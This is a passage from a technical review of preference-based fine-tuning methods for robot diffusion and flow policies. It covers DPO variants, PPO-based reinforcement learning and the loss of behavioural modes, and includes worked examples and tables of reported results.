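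Rho and colleagues tested this explanation. They trained two starting policies on 100 synthetic demonstrations each, with lifting heights spread evenly over 12.5–17.5 cm for one and 14–16 cm for the other. They then applied the same preference for higher lifts to both. The policy trained on the wider range reached about 24 cm with over 85% success, while the other reached about 20 cm and its success rate fell to roughly 50%.

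This is good evidence, from three random seeds on one task, that narrowing a policy's behavior makes it harder to correct later. A team that removes most of the variation to satisfy its first user may find that the policy responds poorly to the second. But the experiment varied only one continuous quantity, the one the preference rewarded. It did not test whether keeping both routes past a post would help someone who wants higher lifts, and Rho and colleagues did not count modes before and after fine-tuning.

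The accumulated successes offer some protection because they still include the earliest rollouts, but this protection weakens as the pool grows. After ten rounds of equal size, the first round makes up only a tenth of the pool, so it makes sense to give the early rollouts extra weight.

A more direct safeguard is to change how the user picks rollouts. Rho and colleagues rank all the successful rollouts together, so if left passes are slightly faster, most of the picks will be left passes. A user who wants speed and doesn't care about the side could rank left and right passes separately and keep the fastest 40% of each. Both routes would then contribute to the preferred branch in their existing proportions. The chosen rollouts would be a little slower on average than with a single ranking, and someone would have to label each rollout by route.

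## Learning directly from comparisons: DPO for diffusion and flow policies

Imitating the preferred rollouts, with or without guidance, makes little direct use of the rejected ones. These also carry information, such as an attempt that clips the post when another passes it cleanly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced for language models, trains on both preferred and rejected examples. It also needs no reward network, which can be inaccurate when labels are scarce. Rho and colleagues suspected that 50 labeled rollouts per round were too few to train an accurate reward network for FDPP, their reinforcement learning baseline.

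### Reading the reward off the policy

The derivation starts from the best policy under a reverse KL penalty, $\pi^*=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(o,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|o)}+\beta\log Z(o).$$

So any policy is the best one for some reward, and comparing it with the reference policy reveals which reward that is. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, the term with $Z$ cancels for two action chunks from the same observation, which is fortunate because it is impractical to compute. With $a^+$ for the preferred chunk, $a^-$ for the rejected one and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, the loss for one pair is

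$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^+|o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+|o)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^-|o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-|o)}\right).$$

With plenty of pairs and a flexible policy, minimizing this loss gives the same policy as fitting a reward and then optimizing it under the penalty. DPO therefore narrows behavior in the same way. Suppose the arm passes the post on each side half the time, and 60% of raters prefer the left. The reward gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$, and training multiplies the odds of going left by $e^{0.41/\beta}=1.5^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$ the arm goes left 60% of the time, matching the raters. At $\beta=0.1$ the odds are $1.5^{10}\approx58$ to one, so the arm goes left about 98% of the time, although 40% of raters prefer the right.

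Unanimous data are worse, because if every comparison favors the left route, the loss keeps falling as that route becomes more likely relative to the right. The optimum is then a 100/0 split whatever the value of $\beta$. When 90% of people prefer the left, ten comparisons will all favor it by chance 35% of the time. With unanimous data, the policy keeps taking the right-hand route only if training stops early or the network cannot fit the data perfectly.

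### From probabilities to denoising errors

The loss still contains $\pi(a|o)$, which is hard to compute for a diffusion or flow policy. Diffusion-DPO, a version of DPO for image generators, works with whole denoising paths instead, because each Gaussian step has a known probability. Using the whole path for every update would take a lot of compute, so Diffusion-DPO applies Jensen's inequality, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains. This gives an upper bound on the loss that averages over single steps, so training can pick one step at random. Diffusion-DPO creates the noisy inputs by adding noise to the finished sample. D3PO, a close relative, takes them from the model's own denoising process, according to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024).

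For a Gaussian step, a smaller error in guessing the noise means a higher probability. Let $e^+$ and $e^-$ be the policy's squared errors on the preferred and rejected chunks after adding noise, and $e^+_{\text{ref}}$ and $e^-_{\text{ref}}$ those of the reference policy. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(c\,\big[(e^+_{\text{ref}}-e^+)-(e^-_{\text{ref}}-e^-)\big]\Big).$$

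The scale $c$ combines $\beta$, the number of denoising steps and a weight for the noise level (*Inversion-DPO*, 2025). For a flow policy, the loss uses the error in the predicted velocity instead. *Inversion-DPO* describes Diffusion-DPO as aligning models without mode collapse, but the loss doesn't guarantee that, since it trains the policy toward the 98/2 split above.

### Getting worse at the preferred behavior

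The loss depends only on the difference between the two improvements. Take a scale of 50 and reference errors of 0.10:

| | Error on preferred chunk | Error on rejected chunk | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Good update | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Bad update | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Both updates open a gap of 0.07 between the errors. Multiplying this by 50 gives 3.5, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(3.5)\approx0.03$ in both cases, even though the bad update has made the policy worse at the behavior the user wanted.

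The updates may also be bad, because the error on the preferred chunk can fall by at most 0.10, while the error on the rejected chunk can rise without limit. Two chunks from the same situation are often similar, so a network that gets worse at one will tend to get worse at the other.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, saw both errors rise when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, even as the gap between them widened. With longer training, the images became oversaturated and developed texture artifacts. Their remedy multiplies the gradient from the rejected image by

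$$\lambda=\frac{(1-\mu)\,\|g^+\|^2}{g^+\!\cdot g^-},$$

capped at 1, whenever the two gradients $g^+$ and $g^-$ point in similar directions. These are the gradients of the errors with respect to the network's output, and $\mu$ is a safety margin. To a first approximation, this stops the preferred error from rising. A learned preference score went from 0.17 with Diffusion-DPO to 0.62 with the safeguard. However, plain imitation of the preferred images scored 0.66. On a larger model, SDXL, imitation lowered the score and Diffusion-DPO raised it, so neither method is always the better choice.

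*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes the same thing in language models, where DPO tends to lower the probabilities of both responses. Probabilities have to add up to one, so if both chunks in a pair become less likely, something else becomes more likely. For a robot, that may be a movement nobody has demonstrated or judged. A true reverse KL penalty would strongly discourage such a movement, but DPO evaluates the policy only on the chunks in its pairs.

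### Continuing to imitate the original data

Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, make a similar criticism. The reference errors in Diffusion-DPO are constants during training, so they shift the input to $\sigma$ without holding down the policy's own errors. Their method, FKPD, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, drops the reference errors and adds a forward KL penalty, which in practice is the ordinary imitation loss on the original dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

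$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FKPD}}=-\log\sigma\Big(-\rho\,\big[e^+-e^-+\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[e]-b\big]\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ sets the overall scale, $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty, and the constant $b$ keeps $\sigma$ in its nearly linear range. An update that raises the errors across the dataset now incurs a penalty.

Removing the reference policy could also increase variety. If raters are indifferent between a common route and a rare one, the preference part of the loss pushes the two toward equal probability, whereas standard DPO would leave an 80/20 split unchanged. The imitation part pulls the policy back toward the data. Shan and colleagues did not test the combined effect.

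The FKPD paper tested the method on six simulated manipulation tasks from MetaWorld, using preferences generated by a script. It compared FKPD with imitation of the preferred segments, with a learned reward followed by offline reinforcement learning, and with CPL, a relative of DPO that uses a Gaussian policy. FKPD had the highest success rate on four of the six tasks with each of two preference datasets. With the larger dataset, it opened a drawer 91% of the time, compared with 79% for CPL. Some of that lead may come from using a diffusion policy. FKPD also scored higher than CPL on four of six D4RL datasets of simulated walking and running.

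A more informative experiment kept the diffusion policy and changed only the penalty. The numbers are changes in success rate or return, relative to the policy before preference training:

| Task | FKPD | Diffusion-DPO | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | +40% | +22% | −42% |
| Open drawer | +47% | +7% | −74% |
| Press button | +59% | +61% | −100% |
| Walker | +75% | −89% | −95% |
| Hopper | +65% | −34% | −98% |
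| Half-cheetah | +15% | −45% | −101% |

Shan and colleagues also tracked the denoising errors on two of these tasks. The errors on preferred and rejected segments both rose sharply without a penalty, rose noticeably with Diffusion-DPO, and stayed about level with FKPD. These results are good evidence for continuing to train on the original data. They are weaker evidence for Shan and colleagues' conclusion that forward KL beats reverse KL, because Diffusion-DPO contains the reverse penalty only implicitly, and they did not test an explicit reverse KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples.

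The experiments measured success and returns but did not count modes. Shan and colleagues expect and want some narrowing, and describe the alignment stage as converging to "more narrowly distributed actions". However, the imitation term keeps every demonstrated route in the training data, including those that raters dislike.

### Limiting how far one pair can push

Plain DPO can also fail badly on a real robot. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, fine-tuned flow-based VLAs on a two-armed robot. One task was to pack two cosmetics containers into a holder. After one round of training, success rates with different losses were as follows, where "new positions" means parts of the table that the original training never covered:

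| Loss | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13% | 5% |
| DPO plus imitation of preferred actions | 87% | 70% |
| Imitation of preferred actions only | 90% | 75% |
| DPO plus regularizer | 88% | 81% |
| All three (FlowPRO) | 94% | 91% |

As in the bad update, plain DPO made the policy much worse than the reference at the preferred actions, even though the gap between preferred and rejected actions stayed in the intended direction. Adding imitation fixed most of this, but the policy still did slightly worse than with imitation alone. The rejected examples helped only once a regularizer limited their influence.

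The regularizer works on the implicit reward $r=c\,(e_{\text{ref}}-e)$ of each chunk, which is positive when the policy is better than the reference at producing it. It adds

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(r)+\log\sigma(-r)\big]$$

for the preferred chunk and again for the rejected one. The term is smallest at $r=0$ and grows in both directions. In the worked pair, the total of DPO loss and regularizer is 2.08 at the start, 2.17 after the good update and 3.10 after the bad one. The bad update is now clearly worse, and even the good one goes too far. The lowest total comes at errors of about 0.085 and 0.115. Unanimous pairs therefore no longer push the policy without limit. But Wu and colleagues train for three rounds and make the latest policy the new reference each time, so the limit applies to each round separately.

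The preference pairs come from interventions. When the robot is about to fail, an operator stops it, the robot rewinds to an earlier state, and the operator restores the scene and demonstrates a correction. The failed attempt and the correction start from the same state but then diverge, so the correction doesn't directly provide a preferred action for later states on the failed path. The training program creates one by drawing a smooth curve from the failed path to the correction and then following the correction. States on the corrected path and in the original demonstrations use the same action chunk as both preferred and rejected, so the comparison cancels out and only imitation and the regularizer remain.

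If the failed attempt was passing the post on the right and the operator corrects it by going left, the curve drawn between the two paths may run through the post, much like the average path that regression produces. Wu and colleagues argue that their curves are safe because each spans at most about a centimeter, and they leave out the last second before the intervention. This argument is convincing for inserting a USB plug, where failure and correction are close together. For a change of route, it would be safer if the operator's correction stayed on the side where the robot already was.

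Over four tasks and two starting models, π0 and π0.5, the full FlowPRO method succeeded 92–99% of the time after three rounds, with 30 to 89 new pairs per task in each round. The baselines were two kinds of imitation on the corrections, training with actions labeled good or bad as in π\*0.6, and a DPO variant that compares whole trajectories. FlowPRO beat the best baseline by two to five percentage points in every case, and each figure comes from 300 rollouts. Wu and colleagues report success rates and completion times, which don't show whether the robot still does the tasks in several ways.

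### Scoring each example separately

Another way to rule out bad updates is to stop comparing pairs. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each example. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, combine it with relative preference optimization (RPO), which gives more weight to pairs that look alike. Their method, RKO, minimizes

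$$-\frac{1}{\sum_b s_b}\sum_b s_b\,\sigma\Big(q_b\big[\beta\,(e_{\text{ref},b}-e_b)-Q_{\text{ref}}\big]\Big),$$

where $q_b$ is $+1$ for a good example and $-1$ for a bad one, and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is a baseline. The weight $s_b$ is larger when the camera images resemble those of an example with the opposite label. (The paper prints the difference of errors the other way round, which would train the policy toward the bad examples.)

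Each example adds at most one point to the score, so a large error on a bad example can only partly make up for a larger error on a good one. With the baseline at zero and equal weights, the reference policy in the worked pair scores 1.00, the good update 1.66 and the bad update 1.26. Under this loss, the good update is now better than the bad one, but the bad one is still better than no update.

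Moletta and colleagues tested the methods on real cloth folding with two small robot arms. There were three garments and three ways of folding each. For every target fold, they used 60 demonstrations of it as good examples and 60 of a different fold as bad ones, and started from a policy trained on the remaining fold. The baseline was a diffusion policy trained only on the good examples. Scores run from 0 to 1 and give partial credit for each correct pick and place. These are averages of the nine published results per method:

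| Method | Average score | Folds where it beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy (baseline) | 0.56 | – |
| DPO | 0.55 | 5 of 9 |
| RPO | 0.61 | 7 of 9 |
| KTO | 0.66 | 8 of 9 |
| RKO | 0.69 | 9 of 9 |

Each result comes from ten attempts, with standard deviations mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, so the difference between KTO and RKO could easily be chance. RKO's lead over the baseline is less likely to be chance, but RKO also had 60 bad examples to learn from. With only 20 good demonstrations on one trouser fold, RKO did worst of all the methods. DPO gained nothing on average, and it produced smaller changes than PrefPI when Rho and colleagues compared the two.

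The scores count only the fold the user asked for. Moletta and colleagues did not check whether a fine-tuned policy could still produce the fold it made before fine-tuning. That ability would matter in a household where two people fold shirts differently.

### When some labels are wrong

Raters press the wrong button, get tired and change their minds. Random labeling errors make DPO's optimal policy less extreme. If 60% of raters prefer the left and a fifth of all labels are flipped at random, the data show a preference of 56%. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy then chooses the left 92% of the time instead of 98%. But DPO also fits wrong labels strongly, because its loss on a pair grows without limit as the policy disagrees more with the label.

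Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, let the policy give up on some pairs. For every pair $i$, they compute the DPO margin $\Delta_i$, which is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. They sum the log-probabilities of all the denoising steps, so they do not need the bound that Diffusion-DPO relies on. Each pair then casts a vote of $\sigma(\Delta_i)$, close to 1 if the policy agrees with the label and close to 0 if it does not. Leaving out two tuning constants, the loss for $N$ pairs is

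$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(\Delta_i)-(1-\gamma)N\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest share of labels that the user thinks may be wrong. A pair with a margin of −5 costs DPO about 5 points and keeps pulling at nearly full strength. Here it costs one vote and has almost no pull.

They tested the method on five tasks adapted from D3IL, each with one preferred behavior:

| Task | Success, before and after | Preferred mode, before and after | Preferred mode with 30% of labels flipped |
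|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 78% → 88% | 20% → 88% | 84% |
| Push two blocks | 58% → 53% | 20% → 68% | 66% |
| Sort two blocks | 82% → 84% | 23% → 38% | 33% |
| Align a box | 5% → 12% | 82% → 90% | 86% |
| Stack three blocks | 23% → 29% | 26% → 52% | 41% |

Ordinary DPO did about as well as RoDiF with clean labels but fell behind as the errors increased. On the obstacle task with 20% of labels flipped, RoDiF succeeded 86% of the time. Of three other DPO variants, the best, CPO, succeeded 77% of the time and the worst, SimPO, 10%. With the penalty strength $\beta$ set to 1, the policy kept its old behavior, and at very small values it became jerky and hit obstacles.

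The test makes label noise easier to overcome than it would be in practice. Vatsa and colleagues paired each of 20 preferred rollouts with each of 20 rejected ones, giving 400 pairs, and flipped the labels of randomly chosen pairs. Each rollout therefore appears in 20 comparisons, and even with 30% of the labels flipped, fewer than 2% of rollouts would have most of their comparisons mislabeled. A team that uses each rollout only once has no other comparisons to offset a flipped label. Real raters also make more mistakes on close calls than on obvious ones, while the test was equally likely to flip either.

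A more serious problem for variety is that RoDiF's loss treats a minority preference the same as a mistake. If 60% of raters prefer the left route, widening its lead always lowers the loss on their labels by more than it raises the loss on the other 40%. The optimum is therefore 100/0 at any $\beta$, while ordinary DPO at $\beta=1$ would give 60/40. RoDiF suits a single user who makes occasional errors, but if a group of users disagreed, it would remove the route that the minority wants.

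Of the four robot teams, Vatsa and colleagues come closest to measuring variety, because they report how often the preferred mode appears. On the obstacle task, that share equals the success rate at every noise level they tabulate, which suggests that every successful rollout went left, the side labeled as preferred. But several of the 24 routes in the original benchmark may count as left, and the share doesn't show how many of them the policy still takes.

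### Choosing which rollouts to compare

In the RoDiF experiments, every preferred rollout came from one mode and every rejected rollout from another. Such pairs train the policy to avoid the rejected mode, which is what the user with a colleague on the right wants. A user who only wants speed can accidentally provide the same kind of pairs.

Suppose left passes take 10 seconds on average and right passes 11, both with a standard deviation of 1 second. A random left pass is faster than a random right pass 76% of the time, so a rater who always picks the faster pass will favor the left in 76% of mixed pairs. If training changed only how often the policy chooses each side, the optimum at $\beta=0.1$ would favor the left by about 100,000 to one, even though the rater never expressed a preference about the side.

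The obvious alternative is to compare left passes with left passes and right passes with right passes. None of the four robot teams tested this, so the argument for it is based on reasoning from the loss. Comparing two left passes gives information about speed or smoothness, but not about whether left is better than right. Training can then make both routes faster without directly favoring either.

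This does not guarantee that the split stays the same. Suppose each side has a fast pass and a slow pass, all four equally likely, and training multiplies the weight of the fast left pass by $e$ and divides that of the slow left pass by $e$. The left side's total weight goes from 2 to $e+1/e\approx3.09$. If the right-hand passes get no training, the left's share rises from 50% to 61%. Equal changes on both sides would keep it at 50%, so each side should contribute a similar number of pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds, in an idealized analysis, that DPO gets no signal about a response that never appears in the data, which is another reason to include both sides. In a real network, the probability of a pass that appears in no pair can still change, because it shares parameters with the passes that do.

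Comparing within modes requires someone to label the route of each rollout, and a rare route may have too few rollouts to compare. The arm will also be slower on average than one that always takes the faster side. Pairs that mix routes are still the right choice when the user cares about the route, and a policy that must avoid one side needs many of them.

The added imitation terms need the same care, because they train the policy to copy whichever modes the preferred examples contain. KTO's labels need it too. If "good" means faster than 10.5 seconds, most left passes are labeled good and most right passes bad. A separate threshold for each side would avoid this.

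Before training, it takes only a few minutes to count how often each mode appears among the preferred and the rejected examples. If left passes make up 70% of the preferred examples and 30% of the rejected ones, DPO will train the policy to go left, whether or not the rater intended that.

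## Reinforcement learning on a reward, with and without a reward for variety

DPO trains on movements that someone has already recorded and compared. Reinforcement learning scores new attempts instead, so the arm can find a quicker way past the post than any in the data. The reward may come from the task, such as 1 for reaching the finish line, or from a network trained on people's comparisons. Neither kind of reward normally includes a bonus for variety.

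### Treating denoising steps as decisions

The best-known algorithm of this kind for diffusion policies is DPPO, which Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*. *MoDex* (2026), a paper on grasping with robot hands, calls it the primary one. Each denoising step draws the next, less noisy chunk from a bell curve with a known formula:

$$a^{k-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(a^k,k,o),\,\sigma_k^2I\big).$$

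DPPO counts every such draw as a decision. An arm that executes 25 chunks in one attempt, with ten denoising steps each, makes 250 decisions. Only the last of each ten moves the arm and can earn a reward. A round of training goes like this:

1. Run the current policy in many simulated copies of the task and record all the intermediate chunks.
2. For each executed chunk, take the reward that followed and subtract what a second network, the value network, predicted from the state. The difference is the advantage.
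3. Give that advantage to every denoising step behind the chunk, multiplied by $\gamma^k$ with $\gamma$ at most 1, so that the early, noisy steps count less.
4. Make steps with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The last step uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits each change. If $\rho$ is the new probability of a step divided by the old one and $A$ is its advantage, PPO maximizes the average of

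$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

Clipping makes training stable, but it doesn't keep the policy near its starting point. Within each round, it removes any gain from making a good step more likely once the step's probability has risen by a fraction $\varepsilon$, which Ren and colleagues choose from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The next round starts from wherever the last one ended, so the changes can accumulate. If ten denoising steps each become 1% more likely per round, the whole chain becomes about 20,000 times as likely after 100 rounds.

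Ren and colleagues gave DPPO no other constraint to keep it close to the reference policy, because they found that the policy keeps moving naturally without one. Noise enters at every denoising step, and the later steps pull the result back toward the demonstrations, so the policy explores variations on the demonstrated movements. When the task was attaching a table leg, a DPPO policy trained only in simulation succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts on a real robot. A Gaussian policy reached 88% in simulation but failed every time on the real robot, where it moved jerkily. Adding an imitation loss to the Gaussian policy's training raised its real-world success to 50% but cut its success in simulation to 53%.

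That is good evidence that DPPO produces usable movements, but an arm can move naturally and still take only one route. Ren and colleagues used the obstacle task from D3IL, with demonstrations of two routes at a time, but they rewarded only the topmost route because they wanted the policy to drop the other. The fine-tuned policy withstood random disturbances to its actions better than a Gaussian policy did, and it returned to its route from a wider range of starting positions. This robustness probably didn't come from having alternative routes, since training had pushed the policy toward a single one.

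Policy gradients can also use a direct estimate of the chunk's probability, which requires the long calculation that DPPO avoids. In tests, this took more time and memory, and success on a task of moving a can fell to zero.

### Making a flow policy random enough to train

A flow policy draws noise once and then follows a fixed path, so its steps have no probabilities to raise or lower. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReinFlow*, add a little noise to each step during training:

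$$x_{t+\delta}=x_t+\delta\,v_\theta(x_t,t,o)+\sigma(x_t,t,o)\,\epsilon .$$

Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution, so PPO can train the policy as in DPPO. The formula is exact even for a policy that generates its action in a single step. A small extra network $\sigma$ learns how much noise to add, within limits set by hand, and is discarded after training. On three simulated tasks with camera input, success rose from 58% to 99% for moving a can, from 35% to 75% for fitting a square nut, and from 30% to 89% for a two-armed handover. Across all tasks, training took 63% less time than with DPPO. However, the policy must already succeed sometimes before fine-tuning. A nut-fitting policy trained on only 16 demonstrations succeeded 3% of the time, and fine-tuning reduced its success rate to zero.

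ReinFlow offers two optional terms that sound relevant to variety, one of which is a Wasserstein penalty. It starts the old and new policies from the same noise and penalizes the squared distance between their actions, which discourages the new policy from sending the arm left on noise that used to send it right. The published settings turn this penalty off for every task. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that a simulated humanoid walked better the weaker the penalty was, and concluded that it is generally unnecessary. Their starting policies were mediocre, though, and a team whose policy already works well has more to lose if training moves it far from its original behavior.

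The other term is an entropy bonus. The paper describes it as the default for tasks with state input and says that tasks with camera input have no regularization. The settings it lists are less tidy: a weight of 0.03 for walking, 0 for the kitchen tasks, which use state input, and 0.01 for the camera-based nut task. In any case, the bonus does little for behavioral modes. The entropy of a bell curve in $d$ dimensions is

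$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\sigma_i+\tfrac d2\log(2\pi e),$$

and the center of the curve does not appear in it. An arm that always goes left gets the same bonus as one that uses both sides, as long as the added noise is equally large. The bonus helps the arm explore around the route it is on, and the noise it pays for disappears with the extra network.

### Small corrections to a frozen policy

A more cautious option is a residual policy, a small controller that corrects a frozen one. The robot executes

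$$a^*=a+\lambda\,\Delta a ,$$

where $a$ comes from the frozen policy, $\Delta a$ is a correction between −1 and 1 in each dimension, and $\lambda$ caps its size. The correcting policy is an ordinary Gaussian one, so reinforcement learning needs no special tricks. *From Imitation to Refinement* (2024) used this approach for precise assembly. The base policy came from imitation, and the correction learned from a reward of 1 whenever two parts reached the right relative position.

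Even small corrections can remove a route. If $\lambda$ allows corrections of 1 cm, no single correction moves the arm from one side of the post to the other, but corrections add up over an attempt, and the frozen policy reacts to where they have taken the arm. A slight push to the left, well before the post, can put the arm in a position from which the frozen policy nearly always goes left.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

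DPPO and ReinFlow assume that a reward exists. FDPP, the method of Chen and colleagues, gets one from a person, who labels 1,024 pairs of states sampled from the policy's own rollouts. A network fitted to these labels gives every state a score, and the reward for a chunk is the sum over the states it leads to:

$$r(o_t,A_t)=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\hat r(s_{t+j}).$$

PPO then trains the 50 denoising steps of each chunk. DPPO credits a chunk for everything that follows in the attempt, whereas here a chunk gets credit only for the states it reaches itself. That is enough for a wish like "stay out of this corner", but it would be a poor fit for one that requires a detour now to gain an advantage later.

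There were three preferences, all in simulation. In Push-T, the tool had to stay out of the lower right part of the workspace. In block stacking, the person wanted the upper block either centered on the lower one or turned to match it:

| Preference | Effect | Success | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, stay out of the area | 0% → 100% of attempts stay out | 98% → 90% | 58 → 120 |
| Stacking, centered | final offset 3.9 → 0.9 cm | 88% → 92% | 122 → 131 |
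| Stacking, aligned | final angle 33° → 21° | 88% → 96% | 122 → 118 |

(The paper describes the Push-T percentages as attempts that enter the area, which must be a slip.)

The weight of FDPP's KL penalty mattered most in Push-T. A large weight left the policy almost unchanged, while a small one let it follow the preference closely but made it much worse at the task. The learned reward scores the tool's position and ignores the block, so a tool that waits in a well-scored spot does as well as one that pushes the block to its target. Only the penalty keeps the arm pushing. In stacking, satisfying the preferences also helps with the task, so fine-tuning improved both, and the effect of the weight was less clear. Chen and colleagues contrast FDPP with DPPO, whose reward comes from the task itself. A team that trains on a learned preference should therefore either keep the penalty or add task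 success to the reward.

The reward is also unreliable in states the policy never visited, where it stays near zero. Comparisons do not fix the zero point of a reward, so this value reflects the network's initialization rather than the person's preferences. If visited states score below zero, the reward favors unvisited ones.

Chen and colleagues measured success and agreement with the preference but did not count modes. Their penalty may do more to maintain success than to keep a second route in use. Dropping one of two equally common routes adds only 0.69 to the true reverse KL, and when the penalty's weight is low enough for the preference to take effect, the reward gained can easily outweigh that increase.

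### Counting modes after reinforcement learning

Longhini and colleagues (ICML 2026) trained diffusion policies on demonstrations with several modes, then fine-tuned them on task rewards with the main existing methods. For each fine-tuned policy, they counted how many of 1,024 simulated rollouts fell into each mode. Every figure is an average of three training runs.

In Reach, an arm touches a ball behind an obstacle from either side. In Lift, it stands a peg upright after gripping either end. Avoid is the obstacle task with 24 routes. A four-legged robot called ANYmal walks to any of four goals. In Franka Kitchen, an arm does three of four chores in any order, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 sequences. The tables give the number of modes with a success rate of at least 80%, followed by overall success:

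| | Reach (2) | Lift (2) | Avoid (24) | ANYmal (4) | Kitchen (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0, 32% | 0, 14% | 20, 94% | 0, 41% | 0, 0% |
| DPPO, two denoising steps | 2, 93% | 1, 99% | 6.3, 100% | 1.3, 99% | 0.7, 56% |
| DPPO, last 10 steps of the full chain | 2, 99% | 1, 100% | 1, 100% | 1.7, 100% | 1, 100% |
| Residual policy | 2, 100% | 1, 100% | 1, 98% | 3.7, 98% | 1, 100% |
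| DSRL | 2, 98% | 0.7, 78% | 2, 100% | 1, 100% | 1, 99% |

DSRL is the noise-steering method. In Reach, Lift and ANYmal, the original policies used all the modes about equally, with entropies of 0.96 to 0.99. The first row shows zeros because these policies failed too often in each mode to pass the threshold.

On Avoid, all four methods reached at least 98% success, but none kept more than a third of the routes. Judged by success alone, all four would have looked like improvements. In Lift, every method except DSRL stopped using one end of the peg. DSRL kept using both ends about equally, and its low count comes from success rates just under the threshold.

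Reach is the exception, since no method lost a side. But coverage doesn't measure how evenly a policy uses the sides. The entropy for two-step DPPO averaged 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.33, which is only possible if at least one of the three runs used one side in more than 90% of its attempts.

The DPPO variant that trains only the last ten denoising steps kept one of the 24 routes on Avoid, fewer than the version that has two steps and trains both. This is also surprising, because the frozen early steps begin to settle which way a chunk goes and so might be expected to protect variety. Either the later steps can still move a chunk from one route to another, or a slight shift in each chunk is enough to bring the arm to a different fork.

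### Why the modes disappear

Longhini and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to two properties of the reward. The first is a shift away from the goals of the demonstrations, which they isolate in a toy task where a point moves from the center of a plane to any of four goals. They trained a policy on demonstrations, then rotated the goals and fine-tuned the policy on the new positions. With a rotation of 22.5 degrees, the residual policy still reached all four goals, while DPPO reached 2.3 on average. With 45 degrees, which puts each new goal halfway between two old ones, the residual policy reached two and DPPO 1.7. All four goals gave the same reward, so narrowing does not require an uneven reward. It probably occurs because the policy has to find the new goals by trial and error, and whichever it finds first is reinforced first.

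The other property is unevenness. The routes in Avoid differ in length, and the paper suggests that training may favor the shorter ones. The usual discounting of later rewards is enough to cause this. Training uses a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, so a success after 25 decisions is worth $0.99^{25}\approx0.78$ and one after 35 decisions about 0.70. This favors speed even though the task doesn't call for it. If the only reward is 1 for finishing, a discount factor closer to 1 would shrink the gap.

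Without a penalty, even a small gap makes the shorter route the only optimum. A reverse KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$ would only roughly double the odds of the shorter route, since $e^{0.075/0.1}\approx2.1$. Longhini and colleagues did not include such a penalty in their comparison. Their results are strong evidence that unpenalized reinforcement learning removes modes, but they don't show how many of those modes a well-chosen KL penalty would have preserved.

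### A reward for recognizable behavior

Their own remedy, Behavioral Mode Discovery (BMD), pays the policy for behaving in ways that an observer can tell apart. It doesn't need a list of modes. For a frozen policy, the procedure is as follows:

1. Add a steering policy that chooses the frozen policy's noise from the current state and a code $z$, a whole number from a small set.
2. Draw a code at random at the start of each rollout and keep it until the end.
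3. Train a classifier $q(z|s)$ to guess the code from the states the robot visits.
4. For each state $s$, pay the steering policy a bonus of $\log q(z|s)-\log p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the chance of drawing that code.
5. For the first 200 epochs, train on this bonus alone.
6. Then add the task reward, so that the total is $r_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,[\log q(z|s)-\log p(z)]$.

With four equally likely codes, $p(z)=1/4$. The bonus is $\log4\approx1.39$ if the classifier recognizes the code with certainty, 0 if it can only guess, and −3.2 if it gives the true code a probability of 1%. The steering policy therefore gets the largest bonus when each code leads to different behavior.

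The average bonus is also a measure of variety. The mutual information between codes and states is the number of nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) that a visited state reveals about the code:

$$I(Z;S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z|s)}{p(z)}\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z|s)-\log p(z)\big].$$

The inequality holds because the classifier only approximates the true probability $p(z|s)$, and the gap is the average KL divergence between the two. A poor classifier makes the policy look less varied than it is. Longhini and colleagues tested the measure on toy policies with one, two and four goals, using four codes. The measured values were 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06, against theoretical maxima of 0, 0.69 and 1.39.

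The classifier takes states rather than actions as input, which also biases the measure downward, because the step from action to next state can lose information about the noise but cannot add any.

The order of the two stages matters. In the first stage, the frozen policy can already go round the post either way, so sending some codes left and others right is an easy way to make them recognizable. If the task reward were included from the start, the arm might settle on going left before the codes corresponded to different behaviors. Rollouts also start short and grow longer during the first stage, because the classifier learns more easily from the first few movements than from whole attempts.

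### How the bonus trades against the task

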